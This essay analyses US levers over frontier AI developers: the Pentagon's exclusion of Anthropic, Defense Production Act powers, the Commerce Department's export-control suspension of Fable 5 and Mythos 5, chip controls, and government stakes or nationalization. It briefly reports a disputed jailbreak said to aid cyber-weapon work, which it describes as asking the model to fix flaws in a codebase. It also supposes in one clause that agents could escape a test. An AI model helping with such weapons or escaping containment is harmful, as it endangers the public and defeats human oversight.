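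The worry about refusals is also partly justified, because an army can read a contract and plan around it but can't be sure how a trained model will behave in an untested situation. Michael made a related point about contractors in a television interview on November 20. In Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he says that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, and asks who is in the Pentagon's supply chain "besides weapons developers". These prohibitions go well beyond the two limits in the court record. He may have meant the stricter commercial terms, which a contractor buying the ordinary version would have to accept.

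Anthropic replies that a customer who dislikes a product's terms can buy something else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Congress wrote these laws to guard against sabotage, which is done in secret, but Anthropic had told the department exactly what it would not support. Anthropic also had good evidence that officials did not really fear it. Hegseth had considered compelling it to supply the same model he called a risk, and the government continued to discuss sensitive work involving Mythos. Henderson wrote in her dissent that the next contractor would have to "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

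The dispute is over whether a disagreement about terms justifies excluding Anthropic from other firms' work as well. Anthropic did not ask the courts to make the Pentagon buy Claude, and neither court said the Pentagon had to. The Pentagon's best argument is that choosing a different supplier doesn't keep Claude out of a subcontractor's product. Lin answered that this reason did not appear in Michael's memo and that ordinary rules for barring contractors already cover many subcontractors.

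The concern that Claude's trained refusals might stop a weapon from firing was reasonable, but the response looks far too broad, especially the president's order, which extended to agencies that have no weapons. An ordinary contract clause keeping Claude out of particular weapons systems would probably have addressed the concern. Lin found no evidence in the record that officials had considered a milder measure, although the D.C. Circuit accepted that none was reasonably available.

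### The terms other developers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Sam Altman said the agreement reflected a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and the principle that humans are responsible for the use of force. These terms sounded much like the limits Anthropic had refused to drop. In an internal memo that soon leaked, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater".

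If a contract permits all lawful uses and lists its principles as things the law already requires, the government can loosen those limits by changing the law or its own reading of it. A limit written independently of the law would still apply after either change. Anthropic wanted an independent limit on surveillance, and Hegseth's January order was meant to keep such limits out of Pentagon contracts.

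The order leaves developers little room to negotiate new contracts, and Anthropic's exclusion shows what may happen to those that refuse. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without warning. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told her that the punishment could discourage the people who best understand the technology from discussing its dangers openly. Their employers had a commercial reason to stay quiet, since a competitor's exclusion leaves more contracts for the others.

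### What a buyer can't reach

A purchaser controls its own use of a product and, through contract clauses, some of its contractors' use. It does not directly control what the supplier trains, how the supplier uses its models internally, or when it releases them to the public. The supplier also keeps its shares, profits and model weights.

Anthropic continued to release models throughout the dispute. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, while the Pentagon's exclusion was still in force, and the offering raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised by listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. But Anthropic had told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Losing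 $4 billion would hurt a developer with $40 billion in yearly revenue, but its managers would remain in charge.

If the Pentagon wanted the network-attacking model, it could demand a version without the public safeguards, insist on being free to use it against any lawful target, and set security rules for the copies it receives. If the developer refused, the Pentagon could bar it from contracts. But the developer could still release the model to the public, and agents running inside the company could still escape from a test. The purchase contract might not even require better protection for the weights the company keeps on its own machines.

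Purchasing affects training indirectly. A developer that wants military customers has a reason to make a model that refuses less. It can build a separate version, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, or train the model it sells to everyone to refuse less. A separate version costs more to build and test, so a smaller company might choose to change its only model. The D.C. Circuit's decision adds to the pressure because how a supplier trains its model can now count as evidence that the supplier is a risk. Congress can also attach ordinary safety duties to military sales. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would address incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers.

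A buyer's threats also lose force when the buyer needs the product. Around April, while the section 4713 designation was in effect, news reports said that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, and notes that Michael described Mythos in May as "a separate national security moment". Excluding a supplier that an agency can't do without may harm the agency's work more than the supplier's business. The power to compel a sale is then more useful than the power to refuse to buy, which may be why Hegseth threatened Anthropic with both.

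## Emergency powers and export controls

Hegseth's threat to make Anthropic supply Claude relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War. A president has several such powers and can use them without a new AI law, although Congress wrote them all for other purposes. How far they reach depends on what the president orders. A president might order the developer of the network-attacking model to serve the government before other customers, hand over the weights, remove the model's safeguards, or stop training a successor.

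Most of the available power comes from two sources. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of other orders and direct industrial resources for national defense. Export control law, mainly the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, or shares some of it with foreign nationals in the United States.

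The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is much less useful and couldn't support any of the four orders. The act lets the government order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret, but developers mostly protect weights and training methods as trade secrets, without filing patent applications. The government could use the act to block publication of a new training technique if a developer tried to patent it.

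The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is broader. Once the president has declared an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, he can block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Treasury has used it to stop companies from providing some cloud services to Russia. But a power to forbid dealings with foreigners does not let the president make an American company work for the government or give up its property. He might be able to use it to stop a training run that a foreign customer was paying for, but the Berman Amendment protects trade in "informational materials", which could include a model's output. The Supreme Court also ruled in February 2026 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, so judges would probably be skeptical of a president who stretched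 it to cover domestic AI training.

### Serving the government first

The Defense Production Act fits this order best. An official attaches a priority rating to a contract, and the company must accept the contract and fill it before unrated ones. If the developer had promised all its computers to commercial customers, some of those customers would have to wait, and the act would protect the developer from their lawsuits. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. A frontier developer could easily afford the fine, but its managers would take the prison term seriously.

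The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president can use this power whenever he considers it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". It adds that he must find that the material is scarce and critical and that the government can't meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The statute requires those findings for orders that control how a material is distributed to civilians in general, so an order that only required one company to prioritize the Pentagon might not need them.

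The act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. In principle, he could reassign scarce data-center capacity from a commercial AI project to a military one. Presidents have rarely used the power this way since the early Cold War, and no court has considered how it applies to rented computing.

Most of the Defense Production Act is temporary. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and at least two lapses in the last 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025. A stopgap funding law that Trump signed in early September 2026 moved the expiry date of those provisions from September 30 to December 11, 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026; The Trucker, *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump*, 2026). If they lapse, agencies can't issue new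 rated contracts but can arguably place new orders under contracts that already have a rating, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*.

A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill that would extend the act to 2031 and narrow the priority power. The president could use that power only after declaring a national emergency or a natural disaster, or after the health secretary found a public health emergency. This limit may be weaker than it seems, because presidents often declare national emergencies and dozens are in force at any time. In June, Representative Warren Davidson offered the bill's changes as an amendment to the annual defense bill.

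The government has also used the act to collect information. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, invoked the act to require companies that trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their training plans, their protection of the weights and the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

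Critics of the reporting duty argued that Congress meant this power for surveying industrial capacity, not for supervising the safety of a commercial product. Defenders replied that a government can't plan for defense without knowing what industry can build. No court decided the question, and a later president could probably make the same demand while the act remains in force.

Another part of the act lets competitors cooperate in ways that competition law might otherwise forbid. Trump used it in June 2026 for munitions makers, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. AI developers would face the same legal risk if they coordinated the pace of their work, as Amodei proposed in September. A president who supported the idea might be able to use this part of the act to remove that risk, if he could present the coordination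 as a defense need.

### Handing over the weights

The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally let the president requisition property, which this order would require, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The remaining power, to demand performance of contracts, applies awkwardly to model weights. Under Commerce Department rules, a supplier can generally refuse a rated order for something it doesn't sell, and most frontier developers sell access to a model but keep the weights. A company can also refuse to supply an item it makes only for its own use if it has filled no orders for the item in two years, which would cover a model used only inside the company. The department can override these exceptions, but a court might then have to decide whether model weights count as "materials".

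A president who simply sent officials to copy the file would face the precedent of *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three because neither the Constitution nor any law gave him that power. The requisition power was still in force at the time, but the government admitted it had not met the conditions for using it.

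Courts now rely mainly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case. Jackson thought a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the act, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's wishes. A developer would argue that Congress took away the requisition power in 1953, so seizing weights defies Congress. The government could answer that letting a power expire amounts to saying nothing, and that judges should defer to the president when a foreign state is close to stealing the model. The developer's argument looks stronger, because Truman lost his case even though the country was at war.

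(One old power of seizure does survive. The Selective Service law still allows the president to take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for military articles. Congress had factories in mind, and nobody has tested whether it applies to a model.)

The government might have to pay for even a lawful seizure. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property. The amount is hard to estimate because the developer would still have its original copy. Suppose the model would bring in $10 billion a year in revenue for 18 months before competitors overtook it, and half of that would be profit, for a total of $7.5 billion. If the government used its copy only for its own work, and would otherwise have accounted for 2 percent of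 the developer's sales, the developer would lose about $150 million in profit. If the government passed the weights to a competitor, the loss could approach the full $7.5 billion.

Courts normally award market value and may exclude many of a company's wider losses, so these figures are only a rough guide. Having to pay compensation also doesn't prevent the government from seizing a model. If the seizure is lawful, the company can sue for payment, usually afterwards, but the government keeps the model.

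### Removing the safeguards

Limits on a model's use can be in the contract, in filters that screen requests and answers, or in the model's weights. Anthropic's two limits on military use were only in the contract. When Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against those limits, he talked about designating the company as essential to national security, according to Mondaq. He never used the act, so the government never had to explain how it would have worked.

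The government could fairly have argued that it wanted the same product on different terms. Anthropic could reasonably have answered that Commerce's rules generally let a supplier reject a rated order from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, and that its usage limits are part of those terms. The government could reasonably have replied that these rules cover ordinary commercial terms, such as price and payment, and that letting a supplier dictate how the military uses a product would defeat the purpose of a priority order.

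Trained refusals are harder for the government to remove because the developer would have to retrain the model, and the act more clearly lets the government put its orders first than make a company create something new. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (jhallard, 2026), by a former frontier-lab engineer, describes a hypothetical developer that refuses on this ground. The developer argues that it has no product matching the request and that nobody can fully specify one, because researchers don't fully understand how alignment training affects a model's intelligence. The claim that no such product exists would be less convincing from a company that already gives government testers versions with fewer safeguards, as several developers do, although lending a version to testers is different from offering it for sale.

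Some lawyers think an order to retrain would also violate the First Amendment, by forcing the company to produce speech it objects to. Appeals courts have held that source code can be protected speech, including in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software. Whether weights or a model's answers qualify is less clear. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The government could also argue that it wanted a tool for its own use and that nobody would mistake the tool's answers for the company's opinions. A developer would probably do better to argue that the Defense Production Act doesn't cover retraining at all.

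Winning in court might not get the government what it wants. In jhallard's scenario, the company obeys but takes twice as long as usual, a few senior researchers resign, and the model the Pentagon obtained is no longer at the frontier within three months. The government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind. This is a thought experiment, and it assumes that several things go wrong. Anthropic kept releasing strong models through months of conflict with the Pentagon, although the government never forced Anthropic's staff to do work they opposed. The point about speed is still a good one, because ordering a company to hand over one model doesn't make its researchers eager to build the next.

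### Stopping training

No existing law plainly lets a president order an American company to stop training a model in the United States. The Defense Production Act is mainly a way to make companies do things rather than stop doing them. Officials could allocate a developer's computers to military work, leaving too few for a training run, but a judge might see that as a pretext if the military didn't need the computers.

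Export controls could slow the development of a model by restricting who can work on it. Under the *deemed export* rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Citizens and permanent residents are exempt. If the Commerce Department controlled the weights of a model in training, the developer would need licenses for many of its foreign researchers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warns that such a control might shut out the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government. A developer with enough exempt staff could continue training. Stopping customers from using a finished model turned out to be much easier.

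### How the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and three days later received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department. Such a letter tells one company privately that it needs a license, and it takes effect without the public consultation that new rules usually require. Commerce had often sent these letters about chips. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that those letters required licenses for deals with particular customers, whereas this one covered every foreign national. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it couldn't check its users' nationality in real time.

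The two sides gave different accounts of the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak that could help make a cyber weapon work, and that the administration acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. It described the technique as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. It also said that outside and government testers had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours before release without finding a universal jailbreak.

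Officials may have had information they couldn't share. But Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to control other models with similar cyber abilities, which is hard to reconcile with a concern about those abilities. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Commerce to lift the controls, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

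Commerce first relaxed the order on June 26, when it let listed American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Howard Lutnick's letter referred to "certain trusted partners" (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days, and customers regained access on July 1.

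According to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, Lutnick reserved the right in his June 30 letter to bring back the license requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments, which included reporting malicious activity to the government. The company could therefore lose its newest models again if it refused to honor them.

### Whether using a model exports it

The June letter depended on treating access to a running model as an export. Rozenshtein separates three things Commerce might control. Control of the weights is the easiest to justify, because they are the technology itself, but customers never receive them. A particular answer might count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to build a cyber weapon. Control of access as a whole is the hardest to justify, since most answers are harmless.

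Harvard Law Review finds the access theory weak. Commerce's rules define an export to a foreigner inside the country as a "release" of technology or source code, and the department said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. Fable users get answers without seeing any weights or code. The government might argue that foreign companies can collect enough answers to train an imitation, a practice called distillation. But people can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the deemed export rule still doesn't cover finished programs.

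Another problem was that one provision the letter cited as its legal basis concerns military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, yet the order applied equally to someone like a nurse in Canada. The letter also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which suits a new AI model better.

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* is more favorable to the government's case. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the technical details later. That is a reasonable defense of acting quickly, but a weaker defense of an order whose recipient didn't know exactly what it had to fix.

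The House seems to have doubted that existing law covered remote use, since in January it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to it. Courts may not settle the matter soon. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit also argues that models are protected informational material, but Commerce lifted the controls a week after the company sued. Congress has exempted export control decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging an agency in court, so companies have to rely on narrower claims, for example that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Because a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, most companies would obey before suing, even if their lawyers doubted the government's legal theory.

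### Chips as a controlled input

Export controls work more predictably on chips than on models. A government can count chips, trace them by serial number and inspect the buildings that hold them. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* says that export controls can only work where there are physical chokepoints. The 18 days without Fable 5 suggest an exception, since a model that runs only on its developer's machines also has a chokepoint until someone steals or publishes the weights.

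The United States limits what foreign developers can train by restricting chip exports, even though it has no authority over those developers. Since October 2022, it has required licenses to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. These rules also reduce American chipmakers' sales, but they hardly affect an American AI developer that runs its own chips in the United States.

The policy loosened in December 2025, when the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. Licensing records released on November 19, 2026, showed that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Lau and colleagues. The Pentagon now lists both firms as Chinese military companies. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a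 second, Tencent's share could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 19 days. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments to China.

Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centers outside China. On November 16, Commerce issued an interim rule aimed at this practice. Remote use is the legal difficulty, as it was with Fable 5, but Commerce arguably has a better case here because the chips themselves have left the United States. It can more easily attach conditions to the export of chips than classify a conversation with a model in Virginia as an export.

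Enforcement has been uneven. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company and major Nvidia customer, faced allegations that it had helped get restricted chips to China. Commerce agents investigated it for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. On November 23, 2026, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List, so suppliers need a license to sell them controlled American technology.

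The affair strengthened a bipartisan push to add chip restrictions to the year-end defense bill. The latest version of one proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely, according to Lau and colleagues. House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding some restrictions, but lawmakers were still circulating revised wording at the start of December. A permanent ban would reduce Nvidia's sales and limit Commerce's discretion. Officials could no longer approve the covered chips after months of lobbying by a chief executive or offer them to Beijing in a negotiation.

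## Public shareholdings and nationalization

An emergency order needs legal authority, and a court may find that the law doesn't authorize it. Owning shares gives a state another way to control a company, because shareholders elect the directors, who can decide almost anything the law allows the company to do. But most public shareholdings give the state far less control than that, because its power depends heavily on the terms of the shares.

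### One company, four kinds of owner

A *non-voting stake* gives the state part of the company's profits and of any rise in its value, but no say in decisions. A *golden share* is a single share or very small holding that lets the state veto specified decisions or fill a board seat, but usually earns little or nothing. Only the other two arrangements count as nationalization. With a *majority holding*, the state has more than half the votes, which in most companies lets it elect the directors. In a *full takeover with compensation*, it acquires the whole company and pays the former owners.

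Suppose the developer of the network-attacking model is worth $800 billion and plans to release the model to everyone next month, but officials want only vetted defenders to have it.

If the state holds a 5 percent non-voting stake, worth $40 billion, officials can ask the company to delay a release, but they could do that without the shares. If the release would raise the company's value by 2 percent, the stake would gain $800 million, which gives the Treasury a small reason to favor the release.

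A veto share lets officials block only the kinds of decision it lists. If the list includes the release of models above some level of danger, officials can block such a release, and they may have paid nothing for the share. But a veto only stops what managers propose, so officials couldn't use it to make the company guard its model weights better against a rival state.

A 51 percent holding would cost at least $408 billion at market prices. The state could then elect new directors, who could limit the release, pay for better security or replace the chief executive. Calling the vote takes time, so the release might happen first. The directors would also owe duties to the other shareholders, who could sue if the board gave the model to the military for free. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the state would also have to change how directors are chosen, because a trust can select most of Anthropic's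 and a foundation appoints OpenAI's.

After a full takeover, there would be no other shareholders who could sue, and officials could simply give instructions. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, so the takeover would cost around $800 billion.

### Intel and U.S. Steel

The American government's stake in Intel is close to the first kind. The shares carry votes, but the government agreed to cast them with Intel's board. It paid largely with grants it had already promised the company. It also received a warrant to buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business. The warrant makes a sale of that business more expensive for the other shareholders but doesn't forbid it.

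Days before the deal, President Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. Trump then suggested the 10 percent stake, and Tan agreed, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

The main American example of a golden share is the government's share in U.S. Steel. In June 2025 the Trump administration let Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company in return for giving the government a single share, which pays no dividend but requires the company to get Trump's consent before moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh, shifting production or jobs abroad, or cutting promised investment. That September, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, reportedly after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that Trump would use the share to block it.

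The government could demand those terms because a foreign buyer needed its approval on national security grounds. An American AI developer that isn't selling itself to a foreign buyer needs no such approval, so officials would have to offer it something else, such as contracts, or threaten it. None of the American frontier developers seems to have issued a golden share. If one did, the decisions that should require government consent would be quite different from a steelmaker's, and might include releasing dangerous models, publishing weights and moving weights overseas.

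The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts 41 companies in which the federal government now holds stakes. Congress has not approved this portfolio, though it did approve the bank rescues of 2008. To acquire stakes, the administration has often relied on the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories. Cato Institute's *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick’s Federal Takeover Attempt* points out that the act does not expressly allow the Commerce Department to take stock in companies it funds. The startup, Pure Lithium, had offered the government 9.9 percent, but Commerce Secretary Lutnick wanted 51 percent and proposed to arrange financing for a factory that the startup would operate but not own. Pure Lithium refused, so a company can still reject a controlling government stake, at least when it has other potential partners.

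### The offer of 5 percent

Sam Altman first suggested a public stake in OpenAI to the Trump administration in early 2025. The idea attracted little attention until June 5, 2026, when Trump told reporters that his team would "look into" having AI companies give the public an ownership stake. Buntz cites a report that senior officials had held preliminary talks with AI companies about the government buying shares.

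The known terms come mainly from a Financial Times report of July 2. OpenAI and other leading developers would each give 5 percent of their equity to a public fund. OpenAI's share would be worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion. Ziady (2026), in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*, compares the fund to the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays residents a yearly dividend. The talks were at an early stage, and the arrangement might need an act of Congress. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*, names Anthropic, Google and Meta as possible participants, though it was unclear whether they would agree. It is also unclear from the reports whether the shares would carry voting rights.

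If the fund paid out 5 percent of its value a year, OpenAI's contribution to the payout would be about $2.1 billion, or only about $6 per American.

The plan seems to have stalled since then. In July, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) contradicted earlier reports that Anthropic had been part of the talks. Trump had ordered a plan for a national sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but Columbia Gorge News reported in June 2026 that none existed. No developer seems to have transferred shares by early December. By then Trump had turned his attention to Nvidia, saying on November 23 that he would have "loved" a stake in it but worried about legal problems, including accusations of insider trading. That worry is reasonable because the government decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China and knows its decisions before investors do.

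### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) in the US Senate on June 18, 2026. The bill would impose a one-time tax, paid in newly issued stock, that would give a public fund half of each covered company. A company with a billion shares would issue another billion to the fund. The company would pay no cash, but each existing owner's percentage stake would be cut in half.

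The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI, including data centers, chips and advanced robotics. Companies that also do other business would have 90 days to split off their AI operations. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) notes that the tax would cover Tesla, Nvidia and Dell as well as the frontier developers.

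The fund would also keep its half when a company issued more shares. Suppose a developer worth $800 billion after the tax raises $10 billion from new investors. It has to give the fund as many shares as the investors buy. The fund still owns half of what is now an $810 billion company, so it has gained $5 billion from the older private shareholders without paying anything. The "one-time" tax would therefore recur every time a developer sold stock to pay for chips, which developers do often.

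A seven-member commission, appointed by the president from lists supplied by congressional leaders, would vote the shares. It would pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. With exactly half the votes, it could block any resolution but couldn't pass one if every other shareholder voted against it. At a listed company it would nearly always win, because many small shareholders don't vote. Its representatives on each board could put those goals ahead of profit, and the bill protects them from lawsuits for doing so. In the running example, they could argue for limiting the network-attacking model even if that lost the company money. The commission would have to publish its votes at least every quarter.

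One clause may defeat part of the purpose. It would bar the commission from using its votes in competing companies in a way that has "the effect of coordinating" their conduct. If OpenAI and Anthropic each had a dangerous model ready, a public owner could in principle make both wait, so that neither lost ground to the other by being careful. A court might well read the clause as forbidding that.

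*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, estimates that a 5 percent payout, or $350 billion, would give every American more than $1,000 a year. The bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell shares, but it does not explain where else the cash would come from. If it came from dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, because private shareholders would receive as much as the fund. Many AI companies spend their cash on computing instead of paying dividends.

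The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee and still had only one sponsor in mid-August (BillTrack50, 2026). Mollenkamp thought it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress (*Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*). It will lapse when the current Congress ends, and Trump could still veto a new version, even though he said in June that his voters' economic views and Sanders's "aren't that far apart".

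### Chips for shares in India

India's government has a stronger claim to equity because it is paying for some of the work. It subsidizes up to 40 percent of computing costs for selected developers, including Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company that builds models for Indian languages. Raj, in *What Centre's proposed stake in Sarvam means for India's AI ambitions*, describes a reported plan to turn that support into a stake of 1 to 2 percent in Sarvam, through instruments that later convert into shares.

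At Sarvam's valuation of $1.5 billion, such a stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. The government has allocated Sarvam 4,096 advanced Nvidia chips, according to Hindustan Times' *Should the government own a piece of AI companies?*. A holding this small wouldn't give the government control, but its power to allocate the next batch of chips might. Das reports in *Sarvam open to govt owning stake in frontier model firms* that the company is open to the government owning a stake, but the conversion does not seem to have happened yet.

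The government has since committed $21 million to another startup, Soket AI. Mint's *Centre leads Soket AI’s $27 million seed round amid sovereign AI push* explains that the money will become equity at the price of Soket's next funding round, less an agreed discount. The government supplied 78 percent of this first round, but its stake in the company will probably be much smaller because Soket hopes to raise $250 million to $300 million next.

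### How earlier American takeovers ended

The United States has taken over large companies before, usually in a war or a financial collapse. In December 1917, with freight cars jammed at eastern ports and coal running short, President Wilson took full control of the railroads under a wartime law. His treasury secretary ran them as one system. Shareholders still owned the companies, and Congress guaranteed the railroads an annual payment based on their average income over the three years to June 1917. Congress also set a time limit for returning them after the peace. Rail unions wanted public ownership to continue, but the government returned the lines to the companies on March 1, 1920, after 26 months. By then it had lost more than $1 billion.

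The US government put about $50 billion into General Motors to keep its 2009 bankruptcy from destroying suppliers and jobs, and received a majority of the shares, about 61 percent. It promised to vote only on a few large matters and sold its last shares in December 2013, at a loss of more than $10 billion. Its most forceful intervention was making the chief executive resign in March 2009, when it was still only a lender.

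The insurer AIG came close to failing in September 2008, and the US government rescued it because officials feared that its collapse would bring down banks around the world. The government's stake peaked at 92 percent. It sold its last shares in December 2012 and reported a profit of about $23 billion on the whole rescue. A federal judge later ruled that the Federal Reserve had no authority to demand AIG's stock in return for a loan, but awarded the shareholders nothing because their shares would have been worthless without the loan. An appeals court set the ruling aside on other grounds. Government control can also last much longer, as with the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which the government took control of in September 2008 and still controlled 17 years later.

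GM and AIG had few alternatives when the government set its terms, and their shares were cheap. A thriving AI developer has much more bargaining power. A government might also keep a copy of the developer's model weights after selling its shares, whereas the Treasury kept none of GM's factories after selling its stake.

### The case for public ownership

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders (2026) propose waiting for a collapse like GM's before nationalizing the two companies. They argue that frontier models cost a great deal to train and lose their value within months, and that free models from competitors, including Chinese ones, follow close behind. If investors conclude that the business can't be profitable, the government should turn OpenAI and Anthropic into public agencies, which is different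 from merging all frontier work into a single state-run program. Research would resemble that of the national laboratories, and the data centers would run like public utilities. Executives would get no golden parachutes, and salaries would move toward civil service levels.

A collapse would solve the $800 billion problem by making the purchase affordable. But taxpayers would then pay for models that lose money, and many of the researchers who make the companies valuable would leave for better salaries. Schneier and Sanders accept this loss of researchers a little too easily. Harish Mehta, a founder of India's software industry association, told Hindustan Times that a model's value lies in the people who keep improving it, and "Those people move." Investors have also not rejected these companies so far, as Anthropic's record listing showed three months after the essay.

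The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett argued in May for nationalizing parts of the industry without waiting for a crash. According to the summary in *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026), they compare AI to nuclear technology, which states control because it can supply electricity or destroy cities. They also argue that a few companies could turn their economic weight into political power, and that the public paid for much of the early research and produced the training data.

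Vikram Khanna, a Straits Times columnist, replies that states can contain uranium, whereas AI has already spread to millions of laptops. That is true of older models, but training a frontier model still takes huge numbers of chips, which officials can count. Khanna concedes that the nuclear comparison has some force for the most capable models. His better argument is that bureaucracies reward caution, so a state laboratory would probably build safer models more slowly. He thinks they would also be less capable. Baig and Annett might accept a slower pace, but it would worry a government that feared a rival's progress.

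Adam Thierer rejects both full takeovers and small stakes in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that an economy discovers which ideas work through competition, and that officials with shares to protect would start choosing which companies and methods deserve support. He prefers broad taxes and general rules. This is a strong reply to anyone who mainly wants to share the money, because a tax on profits can fund the same checks without giving officials shareholder votes. It is weaker against Baig and Annett's worry about safety, because a rule has to describe in advance what a company must do, while directors can step in when something unexpected happens inside the company.

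Concern about concentrated power is a reason both for and against nationalization. A takeover would end a handful of executives' control over the most capable models, but might give that control to the president's appointees. Anthropic could refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance because it was a separate company, whereas the head of a public agency who refused could lose the job immediately. The Senate bill would let the president remove commissioners only for misconduct or poor performance, but in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump dismiss officials with similar protection, at least while lawsuits continued.

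### An owner that is also the regulator

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that a referee with "a personal stake in the teams" causes many problems. A state with a stake in a company might regulate it leniently or make business harder for its competitors.

The federal government already gains when any profitable company does well, because it takes 21 percent of the company's taxable profit. A 5 percent stake would therefore add to the financial part of this conflict, not create it. Yearly checks to voters would be a bigger problem. If officials halted a dangerous model and the fund's value fell by a tenth, a $1,000 payment would eventually shrink by about $100, and voters could blame those officials for the loss.

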